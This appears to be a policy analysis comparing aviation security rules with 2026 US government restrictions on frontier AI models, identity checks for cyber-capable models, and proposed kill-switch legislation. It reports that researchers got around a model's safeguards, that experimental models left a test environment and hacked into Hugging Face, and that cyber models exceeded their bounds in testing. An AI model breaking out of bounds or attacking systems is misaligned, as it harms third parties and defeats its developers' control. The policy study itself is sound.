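The two rules withdrawn most quickly, the lighter ban and the total ban on liquids, had created a lot of work for the people who enforced them or for the airlines. That workload seems to have mattered more than the inconvenience to passengers. Passengers disliked taking off their shoes, but for nearly two decades their complaints had little effect.

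New technology helped end the liquids limit at some European airports, and Noem relied on it when she ended shoe removal. But the inspector general's findings suggest that she did so without equipment that could fully replace the old rule. In Frankfurt and the United States, the liquids limit remains even though some lanes or airports have CT scanners. Replacement technology therefore makes it easier to defend withdrawing a rule, but officials can withdraw one without it or wait years after it becomes available.

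A change of administration was the clearest political trigger for withdrawing rules. Noem ended shoe removal and Quiet Skies within six months of President Trump's return to office. Quiet Skies used air marshals and analysts to identify travellers who might pose a higher risk (Pfalz, 2025, *Trump Administration Poised to End TSA’s Quiet Skies Surveillance Program*). The department said the program cost $200 million a year, had never stopped an attack and had been used to target political opponents (The Hill, *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*).

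The charge of political targeting is disputed. In *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025), Representative Bennie Thompson says Noem was "lying" about it. The lack of a foiled attack is also weak evidence against the programme, because surveillance, like checkpoint screening, might deter attackers without anyone knowing. Whether or not these criticisms were right, the new administration had no stake in defending a programme its predecessors had run.

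A new administration doesn't necessarily want less security overall. The same officials began enforcing REAL ID in May 2025, a month before they ended Quiet Skies. *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program* (Bielby, 2025) reports that the TSA also kept its other checks on passengers and said REAL ID would strengthen them.

None of the withdrawals in the table resulted from a court ruling or an expiry date. Court rulings have given people on the No Fly List a better chance to challenge their listing, but the list remains. The airport rules don't seem to have had expiry dates, so officials could keep them by doing nothing, whereas Congress had to reconsider parts of the Patriot Act because they were due to expire.

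### Exemptions for vetted people

Travellers who have passed a background check have often benefited from relaxed rules before most other people. PreCheck members could keep their shoes on twelve years before most other adults, they are the only people eligible for Gateside, and they may be the first Americans allowed to carry full water bottles through security again. Officials find these exemptions easier to defend because they can say they know something about the people exempted.

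A limit on AI models could change in the same way. If a government barred everyone from using a dangerous capability after an attack, businesses and researchers would soon press for exceptions, and the easiest to justify would be one for users who had proved their identity. The capability limit would gradually become an access control. This would fit the first part of the prediction, which is about the rules that last rather than the first emergency measures.

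The airport record also supports the fourth part, since most of the main rules have lasted for two decades or more. It suggests that the AI rules most likely to disappear would be those that kept thousands of staff busy checking harmless requests. Like the ban on lighters, such rules would soon have opponents inside the companies and agencies that enforced them. Those companies and agencies would have much less reason to oppose cheap software that checked users automatically.

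## The 2026 US order that cut off foreign users of two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new AI models, so their developer switched both off for everyone. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Before they ended, officials had begun to exempt approved organisations, much as the TSA exempted PreCheck members from the shoe rule.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were two versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

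### The letter of 12 June

Nolan (2026) writes in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the problem to senior officials on 11 June. In several calls that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the weakness was narrow. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

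The two sides disagree about how much opportunity Anthropic had to avoid the order. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and acted reluctantly when he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

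Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff.

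Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The government uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence, and the requirement takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

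Nobody outside Commerce had to approve the letter, whereas a board of senior officials could reject the TSA's emergency rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreigner, including those in allied countries.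 In the UK, for example, a member of parliament said hospitals had been using Fable 5.

Both powers apply to exports, and it isn't clear that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule could plausibly cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic with access to the model's parameters. But an ordinary customer only sends a question and gets an answer, and the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers.

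The Commerce Department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that House members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a copy of its abilities. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes software in machine-readable form, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and argues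 that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

No court settled the question. A legal-software company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued on 23 June, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

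### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time. Checking the nationality of each account's owner would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many businesses build a model into their own tools, which send it requests automatically. A foreign employee of an American firm might use Fable 5 that way without logging in to an Anthropic account.

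Airlines were much better prepared than Anthropic to screen their customers, because they already knew passengers' names and had to look for only a limited number of suspects. The June order barred most of the world's population, so Anthropic would have needed proof of status from every customer it wanted to keep.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the models. An American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign one, but the order would have let Americans keep their access if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from foreign users. It shut out foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein pointed out. The order makes more sense if officials mainly feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services, though a spy could use an American front company or a false identity.

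### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details of how those users might use the models. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already exploited the weakness, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

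Kessler denied that Jassy's warning had decided the matter. He told the House, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration was not restricting other models because none exceeded Mythos's capability level. Any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

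In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that other public models could produce the same results, and that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

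Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, had reproduced the findings in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to stop attackers from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. Officials could still reply that a flaw in a more capable model's safeguards matters more, because the next flaw might expose much more.

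On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether he had tested other models by the same standard. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler's answer in July covered "is informed" letters in general and did not address the consultation requirement.

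### The terms of return

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)), and Lutnick could change it at any time. Fable 5 remained barred. For Mythos 5, a user's employer now mattered more than nationality, since even Americans could not use the model if they worked elsewhere.

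On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests and answers, to catch the method Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passes the blocked ones to an older model. Within days some users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and restricting more of their coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

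The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers found both versions of the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, an emergency order over the original version is harder to justify.

Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to assign staff to help test them.

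Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations rather than to all its former partners at once, and said it was coordinating with the government on which others to add. This access control began with the order and continued after it ended, even though export law no longer required a licence for any of these organisations.

### Government selection of early users

OpenAI faced similar pressure in the same weeks. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, and the wider release followed in July.

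Fortune (2026) contrasted the order to Anthropic with OpenAI's arrangement, which OpenAI called voluntary. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff more bluntly in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI went along because it thought this was the quickest route to a broad release, but it argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

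In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people, that the administration was dictating which organisations could get early access to the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

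The denial is hard to reconcile with other officials' public statements. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the House that companies that ignored the voluntary process in the president's June executive order now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers that saw a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably feel pressure to comply with White House requests, even voluntary ones.

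### How far the case fits the prediction

No attack of the kind the prediction assumes had happened by June, so the episode can't confirm or refute the prediction. It does show which tools an alarmed government used when it had no law written for the purpose.

Those tools mostly controlled access, as the first part of the prediction suggests. The letter regulated who could use the models, and the exemptions went to named organisations. But officials worried about what the models could do, and for nearly three weeks the order worked as a capability limit because nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. By July the government had set no lasting limit on capability, and the main restrictions left were stricter inspection of requests and officials' say in who got the newest models first.

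The third part of the prediction, that the state protects the industry, fits the 2026 order much less well. Congress approved billions of dollars for the airlines within eleven days of the 2001 attacks. In 2026 the government threatened a leading developer with prosecution, though it also let the product return quickly and said it wanted to keep America ahead in AI.

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration makes the case harder to interpret. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied that it had any connection to the quarrel. Officials also restricted OpenAI, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, but it might explain why Anthropic received an order when OpenAI received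 only a request. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's model was already on sale.

The episode was also too short to show whether these restrictions prevent attacks or how long they would last after one. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, when nobody had died and many customers wanted the models back. After thousands of deaths, officials would have far more public support for keeping a similar order in place.

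The order might have lasted longer even in June if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones. Most Americans would have kept both models, and those cut off would mainly have been foreigners with no vote in American elections, like most people on the No Fly List. European politicians protested, some calling the order a "kill switch", but they had little power over the Commerce Department. American businesses had more influence, and they wanted the models back because they had lost access too. If AI companies learn to verify their customers' identities, the next such order will be easier to obey and could meet much less resistance at home.

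## Identity checks for access to powerful AI models

When the June order barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had been asking some users for photo identification for about two months. The checks were meant to tie an account to a real person. They couldn't have kept the models online for Americans, because they covered only some accounts and Anthropic accepts driving licences, which don't prove citizenship. OpenAI has gone further and verifies people and organisations before letting them use its models for riskier cybersecurity work.

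### How Trusted Access for Cyber developed

In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that build products on its models. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, an organisation needed a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

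Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them, and the wording may be identical. A model that treats both requests the same way must either hamper the programmer or help the attacker. OpenAI decided to settle such cases partly by finding out who was asking.

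In April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, to a limited group of vetted users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify customers' identities, as "clear, objective criteria" that spare the company from choosing users arbitrarily. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. No law or major attack forced OpenAI to make this shift.

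The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for more dangerous work such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. In November 2026 OpenAI used the Red tier to release GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated "Critical", the highest risk level in its own safety framework. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Outsiders have verified little of this. OpenAI released the model to selected customers, including Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, whereas a strict capability limit would have kept it off the market.

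### What each kind of customer can obtain

The table summarises OpenAI's current published rules. Organisations can also join Daybreak Blue, and most start there. Astra is OpenAI's flagship general model.

| | Ordinary account | Verified individual (Blue) | Approved organisation (Red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks | None | Government ID, hardware key, review of intended use | Business verification, separate review, stronger login controls |
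| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra | Fewer refusals, including on Astra |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | Testing defences by attacking them, writing exploits |

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Persona, a company that verifies identities online, runs the ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

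OpenAI tightened the login rules in stages. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required individuals using the company's most permissive models to have a phishing-resistant login from 1 June. From 1 September, individual members also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Yubico (2026), which makes such devices. The secret part of the passkey never leaves the device, so a thief can't trick the member into typing it as they might a password. OpenAI's current rules gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT but lose their additional access.

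For an organisation, Persona verifies the business and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer manage its staff's logins in one place. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses. An organisation can use Daybreak only for its own security work and can't resell access. Its administrators choose which employees get access.

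The extra access a customer gets varies greatly by tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. The general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests from an ordinary account and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

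For this kind of work, a verified individual therefore gets only five more answers per thousand requests than an anonymous one. The organisation's separate review has a much larger effect. The small increase for individuals limits the damage an impostor with Blue access could do, but OpenAI ran the test itself and concentrated on advanced tasks. An impostor could still benefit from the milder help that Blue provides, such as finding vulnerabilities.

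OpenAI admits that an error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Blue access. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting it back. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Americans on the No Fly List have more opportunity to challenge a decision, but a rejected Daybreak applicant loses much less, because they can still use ordinary ChatGPT and rival models.

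### Anthropic's two kinds of check

Anthropic has a similar scheme for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October 2026 it announced that three tiers would replace the single level of access, starting with its newest models, including Mythos 5.1. Only paying customers can join. Anthropic says unverified users can still use its public models to review code, look for flaws in their own programs and sort security alerts.

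Anthropic had promised in August to widen the scheme, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or improve how others patch it. The credits help make software harder to attack, which is useful even when an attacker uses a model whose developer does not check users' identities.

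The company's other check can affect people who have nothing to do with cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some consumer users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers both free and paid personal accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks".

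Users must show the original document, not a photocopy or digital licence. Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. It may have to disclose verification data in response to a valid legal demand.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* compares the check to those banks and hospitals use for high-risk transactions. Forrester sees no need for it when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a sports team's strategy. A check limited to dangerous functions is much easier to justify than one that any user might face. Forrester also warns that some users may move to a developer that doesn't check identity, or run a model themselves.

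### Renters of computing power and buyers of DNA

A developer can check only the people who use its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers avoids that check, but the cloud company could check their identity instead. It knows who pays and how much computing power they use, though it usually can't see what they ask the model. Companies that sell sensitive biological services, such as DNA made to order, can check the buyer and the product.

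In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" rule for American cloud companies. The rule would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records such as addresses and means of payment, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and on President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

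The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government require a licence when a foreigner uses restricted technology, such as an advanced chip, over the internet. Cloud companies would in practice have to identify their customers to comply, although the bill isn't itself a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse if it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

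Both measures target foreigners, so an American planning an attack at home could still rent computers. They have also moved far more slowly than the companies' own checks. OpenAI went from a pilot programme to compulsory hardware keys in seven months.

### What a verified name can and can't do

Identity checks deter people who are afraid of being caught. This group probably includes most criminals who want money, but not an attacker who expects to die. If an attack happens, a verified name also gives the police a person to look for.

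Checks can also keep out people a developer has already banned. If OpenAI had required an ID for both of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT accounts, it could have refused the second. But she used an ordinary chatbot, which neither company's cybersecurity programme would have covered. To exclude people like her reliably, OpenAI would have to verify everyone who uses ChatGPT, and such a broad check is the hardest kind to justify.

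Linking accounts can expose larger operations as well. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That averages almost 700 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a busy programmer, but the accounts are much more suspicious when linked. These companies wanted to copy a product, not plan an attack, but the case shows how many false customers a leading developer can have.

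A verified name doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of two people who ask a model to map the services a network exposes to the internet. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Proof of where the tester works would help tell them apart, but an employee can also turn to crime. A background check would find nothing on someone planning a first attack, just as an attacker with a clean record could join PreCheck.

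Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals also hijack the credentials of legitimate users. She called OpenAI's 2025 check a "baby step". A hardware key makes it much harder to steal a login remotely, but a member could still lend the key to someone. OpenAI also depends on each approved organisation to choose trustworthy employees.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company therefore also inspects how its models are used. For GPT-6 Cyber, it has added monitoring designed for cyber tasks, and it checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

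Such monitoring also helps when a model exceeds its instructions, a danger that no identity check can address. IBTimes Australia reports that in OpenAI's tests without the safety instructions it uses in deployment, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. A trustworthy customer could still cause harm by running a model like GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### Cato's case against compulsory checks

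In November 2026 the Cato Institute argued that governments should be very sceptical of know-your-customer mandates for AI. It accepts identity checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, but objects to broader legal duties, such as a requirement to monitor every customer who does cyber-related work. The best alternative to such a duty is a tiered rule that requires identification only for functions that could do great harm.

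One of Cato's concerns is speech. Security researchers, academics and journalists often ask models how exploits work, and many might stop if they knew the government could review their questions. Under a tiered rule, they could ask for explanations without showing identification and would need it only for requests such as working attack code. That answers most of the objection, but freelance researchers would still have a problem if the rule copied Daybreak, because individuals can't apply for Red.

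Some researchers already complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A government rule would need to give qualified people without an employer a way to apply.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A company's description of its security work can reveal which of its systems have unrepaired flaws. If a developer had to collect such descriptions from thousands of customers, a hacker or a dishonest employee could steal a list of targets. A tiered rule would cover fewer customers, and lawmakers could require developers to delete records quickly and store identity documents separately from conversations.

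But those reforms would leave the most sensitive customers exposed. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers who don't let it retain their data, so organisations with the most confidential work may have to let OpenAI store it. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the same provider, Persona, and a breach there could affect customers of both.

Cato's third concern is excess reporting. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. If the law penalised AI developers for missing a dangerous customer, they would have good reason to report every doubtful case, and investigators might struggle to find the important ones. A tiered access rule needn't require routine reports. A developer could verify a customer, grant or refuse access, and tell the government only if it found evidence of a serious crime. After an attack, though, lawmakers might well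 want more reporting, as the anger at OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge suggests.

Cato says the bank rules cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about 100,000 reports per investigation. A tiered AI rule would likely waste less than these figures suggest, because they cover only one agency's investigations and the bank rules apply to customers across the whole economy, while Daybreak has thousands of members.

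The history of the bank rules is a better argument for Cato. In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to cut the number of cash reports by at least 30 per cent. In 2001 it found that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement, and in 2020 it ordered a review of the $10,000 threshold. Cato says these efforts failed. A tiered AI rule could also expand and then be hard to shrink, especially if each new incident added another function to the list.

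Cato would rather start with heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. The last is the most convincing because, like a cockpit door, it doesn't require innocent people to identify themselves. Penalties and enforcement mostly come after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the crime could kill thousands.

A tiered rule also has to define the dangerous functions, and Cato points out that "cyber-related activity" could include routine patching as well as testing a system by attacking it. OpenAI deals with this partly by setting different limits for each model. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. The company can change those limits whenever it releases a model. Congress would have to either write a definition into law that might soon be out of date or let an agency keep changing it.

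## AI bills and orders that an attack could bring into force

Most of the six federal proposals in the table would let officials delay, restrict or shut down a model, and none would make ordinary chatbot users prove who they are. If Congress responded to an attack by passing existing proposals, as it largely did with the Patriot Act, it could limit the technology more than its users.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Power granted | Kind of response |
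|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | In a House committee | A model escapes control, or its unintended conduct kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown, or cut off particular users | Capability limit, some access control |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | In House committees | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Capability limit, some access control |
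| American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | In House committees | A developer plans to release a powerful model | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model first | Capability limit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (independent) and Rep. Casar (Democrat) | Introduced in both houses | None needed | Bans the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Capability limit |
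| Anthropic's draft bill | None named | Circulating among lawmakers | Much the same as the FRONTIER Act | A federal judge can suspend a model | Capability limit |
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | In force since June | A developer volunteers a model | Officials test the model and help choose its first users | Access control, hardening |

Five of the six mainly concern release, shutdown or development, and the executive order deals with both models and users. The bill about users that has advanced furthest is the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January but covers only foreigners. The count depends on what the table includes. The table leaves out, for example, bills on lawsuits and disclosure, as well as Representative Ro Khanna's plan to ban self-improving models until safeguards are in place.

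An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 90 days unless the government renewed it, so it wouldn't be the kind of durable ceiling that would count against the first part of the prediction, but the superintelligence ban would be. According to Crowell & Moring, the ban's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If meeting one of these criteria were enough, some existing models might already qualify.

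MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check an AI model for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

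On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The test had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, but OpenAI had not meant them to attack another company. The incident was a loss of control rather than misuse, because no person was using the models to harm Hugging Face.

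Some people doubt that the models went "rogue". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said such incidents trace back to the people who designed the test environments and set the objectives. He wanted the law to hold those people responsible if they were careless. But Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, notes that the main federal hacking law requires specific intent, and that in many recent cases nobody had asked the agent to break into anything.

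Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act. They cited the intrusion and the export controls that Commerce had placed on Anthropic's models in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, although Reason relays concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day as the Kill Switch Act, grew out of a 269-page draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had reported on in early June.

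The intrusion therefore drew attention to existing proposals, largely in line with the second part of the prediction. It also shows that a bill may not clearly cover the event that draws attention to it. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers companies that offer their systems to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that his bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

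### Whether the emergency powers would cover misuse

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers some deliberate misuse of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. The definition does not mention conventional explosives. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan an ordinary bombing, the Commerce Department would probably have no power under the bill to restrict the model, however many people died.

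Commerce would also have to find that the danger was present or impending. Once an attack was over, it would have to show that the model could contribute to another one. This might be easy if the model were still on sale with the same weakness.

The Kill Switch Act is harder to apply because Lieu and Moran wrote it for models that act against their makers' wishes. One trigger is conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least 10 people. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the developer would not have intended it, so the government could argue that the trigger applied. The developer could answer that the model had done what its user asked. Homeland Security would decide first, and a court might not rule for months.

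Both bills would allow something close to access control. A FRONTIER Act order could be limited to "particular persons or categories of persons", which might allow another rule against foreigners like the one in June. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company, in response to an incident, to cut off users whom the secretary considered likely to break the law. This would resemble the No Fly List, but the bill would let only the company appeal, not the users.

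The bills differ more in how they protect the developer. After a Kill Switch order, the developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the developer could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no end date for the order. Defying the order could cost the developer $20 million a day.

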